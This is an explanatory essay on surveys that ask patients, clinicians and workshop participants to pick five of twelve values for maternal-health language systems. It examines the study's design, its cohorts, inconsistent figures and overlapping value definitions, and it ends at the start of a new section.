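# Asking patients, clinicians and communities to choose values for health language systems

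## What a value-selection exercise is and where its lists come from

A value-selection exercise is a survey task in which people read a fixed list of values, such as privacy, fairness or dignity, and choose the ones they think matter most for a particular technology. Researchers who build or study language software for healthcare use it to learn what patients, clinicians and other affected people want that software to protect. The exercise takes participants a few minutes, and the results fit in one bar chart. Its format comes from psychologists' surveys of personal values, and the terms on the list come from ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence. Both sources affect how the answers can be interpreted.

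Antoniak, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *NLP for Maternal Healthcare*, gave the task to people connected with maternal care in the United States. A participant first reads short definitions of twelve values. Privacy, for instance, means strong safeguards, minimal collection of sensitive data, notice and consent. Solidarity means that the system does not increase inequality and that everyone shares its benefits and burdens. The other ten values are fairness, sustainability, inclusiveness, safety, social good, dignity, performance, accountability, transparency and human autonomy. The participant then selects any five "that you think are most important for NLP systems for maternal health" (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). Participants do not rank the five, and they can name anything missing in an optional box.

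Participants can choose 792 different sets of five values from a list of twelve, so they have plenty of room to disagree. But everyone ticks five, even those who think only two of the values matter or that all twelve do.

A health language system is software that reads or writes human language for a health purpose. Older systems mostly extracted facts from clinical notes, predicted outcomes from them, or scanned social media for public health problems. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can also answer patients' questions and hold diagnostic conversations. By 2023 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, was building GPT-4 into its records to help clinicians write to patients. Antoniak and colleagues cite an analysis of publicly released chatbot conversations in which about 3% of queries concerned health, so some people already use a general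 chatbot as a health language system, though it wasn't designed for that purpose.

A stakeholder is anyone who uses such a system or is affected by it. Users include patients who type questions and nurses who check drafted replies. Other stakeholders never use the software, such as patients whose notes it summarises, mothers whose online birth stories were included in its training text, and doulas (non-clinical companions in pregnancy and birth) whose clients may turn to a chatbot instead. These groups can want incompatible things, and they rarely attend the same design meetings.

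### Values, and drawing them out of people

"Value" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. Psychologists use the word for something a person holds. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Someone who values honesty values it at work, at home and in sport, so a value is broader than an attitude to one particular thing. Values also compete, and the trade-off among the relevant values guides what a person does. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and self-direction.

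People who design technology usually use "value" to mean a quality they want a system to have or protect. Performance, meaning accurate predictions with minimal delay, is a value in this sense. Many people want it from software that reads their medical notes, but hardly anyone treats it as a guiding principle in life. A value-selection exercise uses the design sense, and its answers apply to the kind of system named in the instruction. A person who picks privacy for a pregnancy chatbot might well not pick it for a tool that reads drug labels. Schwartz's theory allows for this, as Schwartz (2021) accepts in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that priorities in a given situation may vary around a person's general ones, and that researchers can measure these situational priorities by changing the instructions.

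Eliciting values means getting people to state them, through a question or a task, instead of inferring them from behaviour. The word suggests that people already have the values in mind. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, thinks it very unlikely that most people have a finished ranking in their heads, and points out that respondents will generally answer survey questions even without a settled view. To test whether rankings reflect anything stable, Jacoby used a national American survey in October 2006. People saw five political values (freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality) three at a time, and picked the most and least important of each three. Over ten screens, every pair of values appeared together three times, so Jacoby could check whether each person chose consistently and whether the choices formed an order. For example, someone who puts freedom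 above equality, and equality above morality, should also put freedom above morality. After the November election, the same people ranked all five values directly, and their rankings quite accurately represented the orders built from the pairs.

That is encouraging for surveys about freedom and equality, which Americans have heard debated all their lives. It is much weaker evidence about solidarity in a pregnancy chatbot, which many participants are probably considering for the first time, so some of their answers may be opinions formed on the spot.

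### Why researchers ask

Developers make value judgments whether or not they consult anyone. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) mentions a team that tunes a disease-detection system to catch more cases, which also produces more false alarms. Suppose a tool reads the notes of 1,000 pregnant patients, 20 of whom will develop a dangerous complication. At one setting it flags 14 of the 20, along with 30 patients who are well. At a more sensitive setting it flags 19 of the 20, along with 200 who are well. The sensitive setting finds five more patients in danger but needlessly alarms 170 more, or 34 for each extra case found. Measuring accuracy further can't settle whether that trade-off is acceptable. Someone has to weigh a missed complication against 34 frightened patients, and by default the developer does, though they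 may not notice they are making that judgment.

Consent forms are a less hypothetical case. Hospitals ask patients to let researchers reuse their medical data, but the forms are so long and hard to follow that many people stop reading. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn, 2024) reviews evidence that common designs for these forms and screens put the values of the organisations collecting the data ahead of the patients' values.

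Surveys are needed because developers' values differ from other people's. Jakesch and colleagues found that AI practitioners chose fairness more often, and safety less often, than a sample matched to the American population. A team of similar people will also find it hard to notice the difference, since members of such groups tend to assume that most people share their opinion.

To the objection that laypeople know too little about the technology to judge it, Jakesch and colleagues answer that the questions are ethical, not technical, and that non-experts have legitimate knowledge that experts may lack. That seems right about part of the problem. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a woman who has been through a false alarm knows better than an engineer how much harm one does. But it also matters whether a third setting, with fewer alarms and as many catches, is feasible, and she cannot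 say whether it is.

The exercise belongs to two design traditions, value-sensitive design and participatory design. Value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, is a method for building technology around the values of the people who use it and the people it affects indirectly. Its practitioners move back and forth between conceptual work on which values are at stake and what they mean, empirical study of the people concerned, and technical study of how a design serves or damages those values. Participatory design shares more power with affected people, who are supposed to contribute to the design equally with researchers and designers through democratic decisions. Leimstädtner and colleagues report that critics have urged value-sensitive design to move in this direction and give participants a stronger voice in the results.

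A selection task fits well within the empirical part of value-sensitive design. On its own, it is a weak form of participatory design because the researchers write the list, the definitions and the question before the first participant arrives. Antoniak and colleagues also held discussions and collected written comments, which gives them more reason to call their framework participatory than the tick-boxes alone would.

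### From guiding principles to a list for software

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists measured values indirectly. *The Meaning and Ranking of Values* (Homant, 1967) describes a 1942 test in which people chose which of several groups to join, and a preference for the one with religious ties counted as valuing religion. The psychologist Milton Rokeach, who supervised Homant's thesis, instead gave people the names of values to rank. His first version had two lists of twelve, one of end states such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, and the other of ways of behaving such as clean, forgiving and courageous. People ranked each list from 1 to 12. The lists soon grew to eighteen values each, with a short explanatory phrase beside each value.

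Picking a few values from a list is nearly as old as ranking the whole list. Homant told participants to tick the six values most important to them as guiding principles in life, then the six least important, and to put the remaining six in between. An undated version of the *Rokeach Values Survey* has people tick five values and then rank those five. Ranking also worked on a large scale. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) drew on four rounds of national data in which Americans ranked the eighteen end states.

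Homant worried that the words might not mean the same thing to everyone who ranked them. He had 264 students either write down what each word meant to them or place it on scales such as good to bad, and he compared the values with ordinary words that were about as common. The students who used the scales agreed with one another. Those who wrote answers tended to agree about the ways of behaving, but not about the end states. Dignity, solidarity and autonomy look more like end states than like ways of behaving such as "clean" or "forgiving", so this old result is a reason to be careful with a list of values for AI.

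Shalom Schwartz objected to Rokeach's lists for other reasons. No theory had guided the choice of items, and he thought they left out critical content, including tradition and power. Schwartz derived ten basic values from three things that any human group must handle (biological needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival). The Schwartz Value Survey represents these values with 57 specific items. The respondent reads a list, picks the most and least important values as anchors, and then rates the others on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The theory also predicts which values will conflict, and arranges the ten in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. For example, achievement sits away from benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others.

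Schwartz also tested whether the survey had missed any basic values. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, and the analyses turned up no further basic value. Schwartz concedes that no test of completeness can be final.

The words on the AI lists come mainly from a separate source, the statements of principle for artificial intelligence that companies, public bodies and academic groups published in large numbers in the 2010s. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed these statements in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. According to Jakesch and colleagues, the review found that the guidelines converged on a few central values, chiefly transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, but that interpretations of them differed. Jakesch and colleagues then adapted Schwartz's survey, filling it with values drawn mainly from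 the guidelines, to produce the list of twelve. Two years later Antoniak and colleagues adopted the list and its definitions for maternal healthcare.

Schwartz's theory explained why his survey had those ten values and which ones should conflict, but no such theory supports the list of twelve AI values. The twelve were chosen mostly because institutions that write about AI keep mentioning them. That is a reasonable place to start, but it isn't evidence that the list covers what a patient wants. Jakesch and colleagues say they did not explore what other values some groups would have included. One participant in the maternal healthcare study wished the chatbot had existed during late-night feedings, partly so as not to feel alone. The list does not include company, and "social good" would have to be read very broadly to cover it.

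Some of the Value Survey's practical problems carried over to the AI studies. Schwartz calls the survey problematic online because people must read through whole lists before they answer, and reports that respondents with little schooling find it difficult. Twelve items are far easier to take in than 57, but both AI studies still ran online and used abstract nouns.

### What people say, why they say it, and what to build

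A selection task directly shows only what people say matters when they are given a particular set of words and a particular instruction. It doesn't directly show why they say it or what somebody should build, though researchers and their readers often want one exercise to settle all three questions.

Ticking a value on a list doesn't record why someone chose it. Three pregnant women might all choose privacy for different reasons. One lives where records of her pregnancy could become evidence against her, a danger that Antoniak and colleagues raise. Another expects an insurer to use her questions to set her premium. The third shares a phone with a partner she is afraid of. Privacy is selected three times, but a developer cannot tell from the count whether to stop keeping conversations, forbid the sale of data, or add a button that hides the screen. Learning the reasons takes interviews, open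 questions or group discussion.

Knowing the reasons would still not settle what to build. Jakesch and colleagues say explicitly that although most of their respondents put safety ahead of autonomy, it does not follow that safety ought to come first. They propose a modest use for such majorities: guidelines could ask developers to justify going against a widely held preference. That seems about the right weight to give a survey, because it requires the people with the power to decide to explain themselves, while leaving open the possibility that the majority is wrong or is not the group at risk. For example, if only two patients in thirty choose inclusiveness, and those two are the ones who speak little English, the majority's choice does not make it acceptable for the chatbot to misunderstand them.

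## A worked case from maternal healthcare in the United States

In 2023, Antoniak and colleagues put their value question to 99 people in three groups. One group was 39 people who attended an online workshop on maternal health. The other two were 30 healthcare workers and 30 "birthing people", the study's term for people who had given birth in the previous five years. These 60 people took part individually and were paid through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. Everyone tried a chatbot, talked or wrote about it, and filled in a questionnaire that included the value question among many other items.

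### Who took part, and what they had heard beforehand

The Center for Health Justice at the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), a medical nonprofit, hosted the workshop on 18 May 2023. Anyone could register, and the center found participants through its mailing list, social media and word of mouth. The invitation, AAMC Center for Health Justice's *Maternal Health Equity Workshop* (2023), told readers that they would help write principles to make any use of NLP for maternal health equity "by design, anti-racist and anti-discriminatory". Most of those who signed up therefore presumably shared that aim.

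They then heard more than two hours of talks before using the chatbot. The slides are in AAMC's *Maternal Health Equity Workshop* (2023). Bianca Dickerson-Williams, who founded an organisation for women of color, opened with her own story from the delivery room and figures on the deaths of Black mothers and infants. Antoniak then introduced language models and listed four risks: they are hard to interpret, they handle languages other than English poorly, they absorb bias and can make it worse, and their enormous datasets are hard to document.

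People who use the technology spoke next. Researchers from MedStar Health, a hospital group, presented evidence that the odds of having a negative description in their clinical notes were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. A physician from Massachusetts General Hospital showed a model that predicts severe pregnancy complications from patient records. It identified about 29% of cases, compared with 24% for the existing manual score. Another speaker described a tool in Kenya that sorts pregnant women's text messages by urgency and had cut the helpdesk's workload by about 12%. The last talk before the exercise was about technology and society.

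Most of the 39 people who answered the workshop survey were not clinicians. Many worked for community nonprofits, in public health or in research, and only about 8% were doulas. About 41% were Black and 41% white, and 30% had a PhD. Before the workshop, they knew less about AI than the online participants did.

The online cohorts heard no talks. Participants had to be over 18 and live in the United States. The birthing cohort was limited to people who had given birth between 2018 and 2023, and the healthcare cohort to people who had ever worked in any healthcare profession. The thirty people in the healthcare cohort included about six nurses, five pharmacy workers and three physicians. Only a third had ever worked in maternal or perinatal care, so their answers are weak evidence about what midwives or obstetric nurses want. The two cohorts' backgrounds also overlap, since six of the thirty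 people in the birthing cohort had worked in healthcare.

Antoniak and colleagues chose maternal health partly because Black women in the United States are three times more likely than white women to die in childbirth. But only five people (17%) in the birthing cohort, who answered as patients, were Black, while about 73% were white. All three cohorts had few Asian participants. The researchers tried to recruit more through Prolific, but very few people there met the other conditions.

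### From the chatbot to the five ticks

The chatbot was a simple web page built around GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The more capable GPT-4 already existed, but GPT-3.5 cost less and its usage limits suited a workshop where more than a hundred people typed questions at once. The page included a privacy warning, an instruction to always seek a professional's advice, and sample questions. Many participants had never directly used a modern language model before.

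Workshop participants also described a situation in which somebody might want an answer, put the question to the chatbot and rated its reply. *Natural Language Processing for Maternal Healthcare*, a talk by the lead researcher, Antoniak (2024), includes examples in its slides. In one, a Middle Eastern patient's doctor keeps dismissing her symptoms, and she asks how to make him take her seriously. In another, a woman wants to wait for labor to begin by itself, but her provider wants to induce it. Antoniak tallied the themes in the questions and found 38 about interpreting symptoms, 15 about inequity, 14 about dismissal and 13 about race. These questions are good for testing a health chatbot, and they also show what was on participants' minds shortly before they chose their values.

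The workshop then split into eight virtual rooms for a half-hour discussion, moderated by the researchers and trained volunteers. The prompts asked about the chatbot, dream tools, tools that nobody should build, who would gain or lose, and the principles that should guide NLP in maternal health. Online participants answered the same prompts alone, in writing. Antoniak and colleagues list the discussion before the survey. If the workshop followed that order, participants had just discussed principles with other people who cared about maternal health equity when the survey asked them which principles mattered most.

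Before choosing values in the questionnaire, participants read on the consent page that their answers would help create guiding principles for AI in maternal health. They then rated how far they trusted people in general and healthcare providers in particular, and said how familiar they were with AI. They also agreed or disagreed with two favourable statements about AI (such as that it removes tedious work) and two unfavourable ones (such as that it turns people into numbers). Next they saw the definitions and the instruction "Please select any five values from the list below". The list gave twelve values in this order: fairness, privacy, sustainability, inclusiveness, safety, social good, dignity, performance, accountability, transparency, human autonomy and solidarity. Antoniak and colleagues do not report shuffling them. Participants then answered questions about where people look for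 health information, who would benefit from a chatbot, and their own backgrounds.

The instruction asked about "NLP systems for maternal health", which covers much more than a chatbot. Online participants had just used one chatbot and no other system, while workshop participants had also seen software that looks for bias in doctors' notes, predicts complications and sorts text messages. The researchers gave everyone example applications, which would have narrowed the gap, but the cohorts may still have had different systems in mind. Someone who has just typed a worry into a chatbot might think first of whether the answer is right and who can see the question, while someone who has spent the morning on hospital records might think first of the patients those records misdescribe.

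### What the three cohorts chose

Safety and privacy are at the top of the published chart, and sustainability and solidarity are at the bottom. Antoniak and colleagues highlight seven values on which the cohorts differed.

| Value | Chosen more often by | Than by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, privacy, performance | Birthing people and healthcare workers | Workshop participants |
| Inclusiveness | Workshop participants | Birthing people and healthcare workers |
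| Human autonomy | Birthing people and workshop participants | Healthcare workers |
| Transparency, accountability | Healthcare workers | Birthing people and workshop participants |

Overall, the two online cohorts answered more like each other than like the workshop participants. The exceptions were human autonomy, transparency and accountability, where birthing people answered more like the workshop participants than like the healthcare workers.

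In the 2024 talk, Antoniak summarizes the result as "Different groups prioritize different values". That is a fair summary of the ticks, but they don't measure how much each group cared about a value. Everyone had exactly five choices, so a workshop participant who used one on inclusiveness had to leave out something else, perhaps safety, even if she would have been horrified by an unsafe chatbot. The lower count for safety in the workshop therefore shows that more participants there preferred to use their five ticks on other values, not that they cared less about safety than the online participants did.

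The sizes of these differences are hard to recover from the paper. Antoniak and colleagues report them in words and in a bar chart, which shows each value's share of all choices, not the percentage of people who chose it. They released the survey answers in supplementary materials and in a public GitHub repository. They first removed the workshop participants' demographic details, because people who had met in the discussion rooms might recognise one another. But the paper has no table of counts and doesn't give the repository's address. A reader who has only the paper can't tell whether "more often" means two more people or ten, and in a cohort of thirty, a difference of two people is nearly seven percentage points.

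At least five of the thirty people in the birthing cohort chose sustainability, although it finished second from last. This follows from the appendix's table of values that people tended to choose together, which leaves out any value with fewer than five selections but includes sustainability for this cohort. A value can therefore rank low on the chart even if a fair number of people care about it.

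Antoniak and colleagues also checked whether people within a cohort chose differently depending on their trust in others, their trust in healthcare providers, or their feelings about AI. They did not find large differences. I would expect that result from samples this small whether or not differences exist, because splitting thirty people by level of trust leaves at most about fifteen in the smaller group.

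### Figures that disagree

Several numbers in the published paper conflict with one another or with other records of the study. Most of these conflicts have innocent explanations, but a reader who wants to reuse the results has to find them.

The simplest discrepancy is in the length of the list. Antoniak and colleagues write in the methods section that participants selected five out of ten values, but in the chart's caption they write twelve. Twelve is right, because the questionnaire has twelve options and the chart has twelve sets of bars. The error first appears in the second draft and is absent from the first, *Designing Guiding Principles for NLP for Healthcare* (Antoniak, Naik and colleagues, 2023). It would matter to anyone who took the design from the methods section alone. A person choosing five values at random would pick any given one half the time from a list of ten, but only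 about 42% of the time from a list of twelve, so the same count would look less impressive to a reader who assumed ten.

The study's diagram gives 236 workshop participants, while the abstract and the survey tables give 39. *Methods* (2023), by the workshop's host, the AAMC Center for Health Justice, explains that 236 people took part in the session and 39 of them answered the survey. The three survey cohorts total 99 people, so the first draft's remark that the researchers had asked "over 100 people" also makes sense only if it includes people who did not fill in the survey.

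About one workshop participant in six answered the survey, and nobody knows how the other 197 would have chosen. The 39 who answered wanted both to attend an event about equity and to fill in a form about it. The bars for the workshop cohort show the choices of those 39 people, and are much weaker evidence about the workshop as a whole, and weaker still about community health workers in general.

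The size of the birthing cohort is less clear. AAMC Center for Health Justice reports that the team repeated the exercise with 53 people who had given birth in the previous five years, but the published paper includes only 30. Neither document explains the difference. The team may have excluded 23 people's answers for good reasons, such as failed eligibility checks, or it may have counted people differently at the two dates. The reason matters because dropping more than four in ten respondents could easily change which values rank highest.

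The table of participants puts 10% of the birthing cohort, or three of its thirty people, in the age band from 65 to 74, which is not credible for people who had given birth in the previous five years. Perhaps somebody mislabelled a band, since the row has no entry for ages 18 to 24, where three new mothers would be unsurprising. If so, nothing else changes. But participants on a paid platform have a reason to claim experiences they haven't had, and if three people did so, 15 of the cohort's 150 choices came from people who should not have been in it. The released answers might show which explanation is right, though the percentages alone can't.

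Another discrepancy in the same table is harmless. The percentages for the workshop cohort fit 37 people rather than 39, probably because two people skipped the optional background questions. For example, 27% of the cohort worked in population or public health research. Ten people out of 37 is 27%, but ten out of 39 would be 26% and eleven would be 28%. The age bands work out at 13, 11, 7, 4 and 2 people, which also adds up to 37. This arithmetic takes a few minutes and is worth doing on any small survey, because it shows how many people each percentage is based on.

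One stated aim of the survey was to "build collaborative rankings of values", but participants filled it in individually and did not rank the values. The bars are ordered by how many people ticked each value, which can differ from any order the participants had in mind. Suppose all thirty people in a cohort consider safety the fifth most important value but disagree about the first four. Safety then gets thirty ticks and the tallest bar, although nobody thinks it matters most. It would be accurate to describe safety as the value most often among participants' five choices, but not as their top priority.

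It is also better to quote the published paper, which leaves out two claims from the first draft. In the draft's text, Antoniak and colleagues wrote that birthing people were more consistent in their selections and that healthcare workers varied more. In a caption, they wrote that the workshop participants were less consistent than either group.

### Why the cohorts might differ

Antoniak and colleagues name three likely reasons for the differences but say they "cannot make any conclusive causal claims". The groups have different personal interests. The workshop participants had just listened to hours of lectures about bias in NLP, which may have influenced their answers. They had also chosen to attend an event about maternal health equity, whereas the online participants had responded to an offer of paid work, at an average of $15 an hour.

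Any of the three reasons could explain the researchers' result for inclusiveness. A community health worker might choose it because she meets excluded patients in her job, because she has just heard a morning of talks about racial bias, or because people who sign up for such talks are more likely to value inclusiveness already. The workshop participants answered only once, after the talks, so their answers cannot show which reasons applied.

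Priming fits some of the other results poorly. Difficulty of interpretation was the first risk on Antoniak's slide that morning, so a simple priming effect should have made transparency more popular in the workshop. Yet workshop participants chose transparency less often than healthcare workers who had heard no lecture. The definition of fairness explicitly mentions bias, but fairness is not among the values on which Antoniak and colleagues report a difference. The talks also covered more than bias, since participants heard about a triage tool that was working well in Kenya. None of this rules out priming, because the lectures may have raised interest in transparency from a very low starting point, or moved people towards inclusiveness at the expense of all the other values. But it would be hasty to explain the whole pattern by saying that participants had just heard about bias.

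Workshop participants held less positive views of AI than the online cohorts. The researchers measured these views in the same survey, after the talks, so the difference may have arisen during the morning rather than before it. The question about familiarity is safer because it asked workshop participants how familiar they had been before the event.

The comparison between birthing people and healthcare workers is easier to interpret. Both cohorts came from the same platform, were paid, used the chatbot alone and heard no lectures. Neither lectures nor the choice to attend an equity workshop can therefore explain why birthing people chose human autonomy more often and healthcare workers chose transparency and accountability more often. Their different interests may explain it. A nurse who acts on software's advice may have to answer for the outcome, so she has reason to care how the software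 reached its conclusion and who is liable. A pregnant woman may care more about whether she still makes the decision. This is a guess, because the questionnaire did not ask people why they chose as they did. With thirty people in each group, chance could also produce some difference. The groups differed in other ways as well. For example, about a fifth of the healthcare workers were men.

Antoniak and colleagues also state limitations that affect how widely their findings apply and whether others can repeat the study. The birthing people all lived in the United States and spoke English, and some had given birth during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected their experience of care. OpenAI kept updating GPT-3.5, so another team could not be sure of showing its participants the same demonstration.

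The researchers therefore recommend bringing out disagreements between groups instead of forcing agreement, so their chart shows the three cohorts separately. A merged ranking would have depended on how many people in each cohort happened to respond. The workshop's 39 surveys make up 39% of all responses. If all 236 workshop participants had filled in the form, their share would have been about 80%, and the merged ranking could have changed without anyone changing their mind.

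## Writing the list of values and their definitions

Participants in the maternal health study could choose only values already on the list, so the chart partly reflects earlier decisions that other people made for other purposes.

### From 84 guidelines to twelve items

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, nearly nine in ten of them dating from after 2016. They grouped related terms under eleven principles and counted how many documents mentioned each one. The last column shows how Jakesch and colleagues handled each principle in their United States survey.

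| Principle in the guidelines | Documents that mention it, of 84 | Item in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Transparency |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Fairness |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability |
| Privacy | 47 | Privacy |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Social good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Human autonomy |
| Trust | 28 | None |
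| Sustainability | 14 | Sustainability |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Solidarity |

The other two of the twelve values are performance and inclusiveness. Jakesch and colleagues added performance because AI researchers use it to compare models and to decide whether to deploy them. They don't explain where inclusiveness came from. They say they took nine principles from the review, added performance and dropped trust, which gives nine values, not twelve. Of the three missing values, sustainability and solidarity are in the review, but Jobin and colleagues had counted "inclusion" as part of justice and fairness, along with equality, equity and diversity. So one principle in the review became two items in the survey, which affects how many choices each can receive.

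The counts reflect the concerns of the organisations that wrote the guidelines. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies issued 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third, while African and South American countries appeared only through international bodies. Judging by the titles, five of the documents deal specifically with health, and no patients' organisation issued any of them.

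Some principles are also easier to write rules about. Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey of the public and health professionals in Wales, suggest this is one reason transparency is so common in guidelines. A rule can require a company to disclose something, but whether a system benefits patients depends on how a hospital uses it and whether it suits the people treated there. Solidarity may be rare in guidelines for a similar reason.

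Jakesch and colleagues tested their wording in four online pilots, with 40, 80, 40 and 160 people. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and wrote comments. They had trouble with "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the researchers changed these to "safety" and "social good". The team also wrote "human autonomy" in full, so that nobody would think of self-driving cars and robots.

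"Safety" is a reasonable plain word for avoiding harm, but "social good" is further from the meaning of beneficence. In medicine, beneficence concerns the good of the patient being treated. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* (Macri and Roberts, 2023) defines it as promoting the highest quality of safe and effective care. The survey's definition of social good covers human well-being, peace, happiness and socio-economic opportunity, all examples that Jobin and colleagues had listed from various guidelines. A pregnant woman who mainly wants the chatbot to help her probably wouldn't look for that under an item that mentions peace. Social good finished third from last in the maternal health study, while beneficence came first in the Welsh survey. The wording could explain part of that gap, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

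Jakesch and colleagues dropped trust because it seemed too general and overlapped with transparency and accountability. The Welsh team dropped it as well, but for a different reason. Its advisers thought that people's trust would follow if developers applied the other ten principles properly. The team had to lose one anyway, because Microsoft Forms, the software it used, allowed no more than ten options in a ranking question. (The advisers would have preferred five.)

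Both arguments for dropping trust are sensible, but neither team applied its argument consistently. Social good is at least as general as trust and could also follow from getting the other values right. Inclusiveness overlaps with fairness more obviously than trust does with transparency. Patients may also mean something different by trust. Macri and Roberts describe it as an essential part of the relationship between patient and clinician, which a well-documented chatbot could still damage.

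### Five definitions compared

The appendix to the general survey defines only seven of the twelve values, so the full set has to come from Antoniak and colleagues. They changed "AI" to "NLP" in the definitions, but missed it in five, and otherwise left the wording general. None of the twelve definitions mentions a patient, a clinician or a pregnancy. These are paraphrases of the five definitions that overlap most.

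| Value | What the system does | What its developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Treats all people equally; works equally well whatever someone's race, gender, sexual orientation or ability | Try to keep it from reinforcing biases or stereotypes |
| Inclusiveness | Empowers everyone and engages all people | Consider the needs of people who might otherwise be excluded or marginalised |
| Solidarity | Does not increase inequality; leaves no one behind | Try to see that everyone shares the prosperity and the burdens it creates |
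| Dignity | Upholds the inherent worth of every individual | Ensure that it respects human rights and does not diminish dignity |
| Human autonomy | Avoids reducing people's agency | Try to ensure that it offers choices and preserves or increases people's control over their lives |

An easy way to find overlapping definitions is to describe one failure and see how many of them cover it. Suppose a pregnancy chatbot gives careful answers in English and vague ones in Spanish. A participant who objects could choose fairness, because the system doesn't work equally well for everyone. She could also choose inclusiveness, because nobody considered the needs of Spanish speakers, or solidarity, because the system leaves them behind. Three participants with the same complaint could therefore choose three different values.

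Dignity and human autonomy overlap too. Suppose software labels a woman high-risk and her clinic books an induction without asking her. She has lost control over a decision about her own body, and the clinic has treated her as a case to process. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines hardly ever defined dignity, and instead described it through concerns such as avoiding harm, not forcing people to accept a technology, and telling them when they are dealing with a machine. On the survey's list, those concerns come closest to safety, human autonomy and transparency. The survey's definition of dignity is partly circular, because it defines respecting dignity as making sure the system does not diminish it.

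Other values on the list overlap in similar ways. The definition of privacy includes asking for consent, which Jobin and colleagues counted under autonomy. Accountability includes a way to appeal, which they counted under justice and fairness. A pregnant woman with a severe headache and blurred vision may have a dangerous blood-pressure disorder, so a chatbot that tells her to lie down for an hour fails on both performance and safety.

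Some definitions combine two claims, and a reasonable person could accept one and reject the other. The definition of fairness says that the system should treat everyone equally and also work equally well for everyone. A chatbot that tells every worried user to call their doctor treats them all alike, but the advice is of little use to someone without a doctor. Antoniak and colleagues themselves advise developers that giving everyone the same treatment, whatever their circumstances, can be inequitable. Someone who agrees with them has a reason to reject the first sentence of the fairness definition and accept the last.

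The definition of privacy also combines consent with limits on data collection. A woman might insist that the system ask for her consent but be happy for it to collect her whole medical history if that improves its advice. Performance covers accuracy and speed, and plenty of people would wait longer for a better answer. If a participant could want one half of a definition without the other, researchers can't tell from a tick which half she chose.

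The definition of solidarity includes two demands. Many people would agree with the modest one, that a chatbot should not make inequality worse. The other is very large, and it is much harder to say what it would mean for everybody to share the prosperity and burdens that a chatbot creates. The wording is close to that of *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence* (Luengo-Oroz, 2019), which Jakesch and colleagues do not cite. Luengo-Oroz, then at the United Nations, was writing about automation and the danger that AI could leave whole groups of people without a place in the economy. The essay's remedies include taxes on robots and royalties for people whose data trains a model, so that doctors who teach software to recognise a disease would earn something each time it made a diagnosis.

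Those proposals are serious, but they have little to do with what someone wants from a tool that answers questions about morning sickness. Solidarity came last in the maternal health study, although interviews suggest that it matters to birth parents. The parents may have been thinking of support from other people, which the definition does not mention.

Eleven of the twelve definitions, all except social good, describe what developers do. Jakesch and colleagues wrote a general sentence followed by an example of steps a developer might take, so that abstract words would have some practical meaning. This helps with sustainability, for instance, which they define in terms of electricity and waste. Their definition is much clearer than the mixture of ecology, peace and job losses that Jobin and colleagues found under that heading in the guidelines.

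The list presents every value as the software company's responsibility, even though a hospital decides whether a patient's chat goes into her record and a nurse decides whether to read a drafted reply before sending it. Only the definition of accountability mentions "operators". Eleven definitions also include the phrase "as far as possible", so a participant who regards privacy as a right finds it defined as something the company should try to protect. The definition of dignity omits the phrase, which makes dignity sound like a firmer commitment than the other values for no apparent reason.

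How much the definitions matter depends on whether people read them. In the general survey, a definition appeared only when the participant moved the pointer over a value, so someone in a hurry could choose among twelve familiar words without reading any of the definitions.

### How overlap changes the counts

Splitting a value into overlapping items can make it look less important, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people choose five values each, and 60 of them use one choice on equity. If the list has a single item called equity, that item gets 60 choices. If it has fairness, inclusiveness and solidarity instead, and the same 60 people still use one choice each and divide evenly, each item gets 20. If privacy gets 45 choices on both lists, it ranks below equity on the first but above all three equity items on the second.

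The opposite can also happen. Suppose a woman can choose five values, and she cares about equity, safety, human autonomy, privacy and performance. If the list has one equity item, she ticks those five. If it has three, she may feel that all three describe what she wants and tick them all, then use her last two choices on safety and human autonomy. She would then leave out privacy and performance, although she cares about them as much as before.

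If twenty people in the hundred do what she did, and nobody else chooses any of the three equity items, each item again gets 20 choices. The three bars look the same as when sixty people gave one choice each, so a reader can't tell from the chart whether most people share an interest or a fifth of them hold it strongly. The individual answers show the difference, because 60 people chose at least one of the three items in the earlier case and only 20 did in this one. The chart alone shows only that the number is between 20 and 60.

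Combining similar items after the survey creates another problem, because a group of three items has three chances of being chosen. Someone who ticks five of the twelve values at random will include any particular one about 42% of the time, but at least one of a given three about 84% of the time. A combined figure of 60% would therefore look high beside the single items, even though it is lower than random ticking would produce. Removing the overlap before the survey is better than correcting for it later.

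The published results of the maternal health study do not show whether either effect occurred. Antoniak and colleagues list the pairs of values that each cohort chose together most and least often, adjusted for the popularity of each value. Fairness and inclusiveness are not among the listed pairs for any cohort. Healthcare workers chose inclusiveness and privacy together less often than the popularity of each would suggest, which is consistent with crowding out. But there were only thirty healthcare workers, and a limit of five choices tends to produce this pattern anyway.

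### What the guidelines leave out

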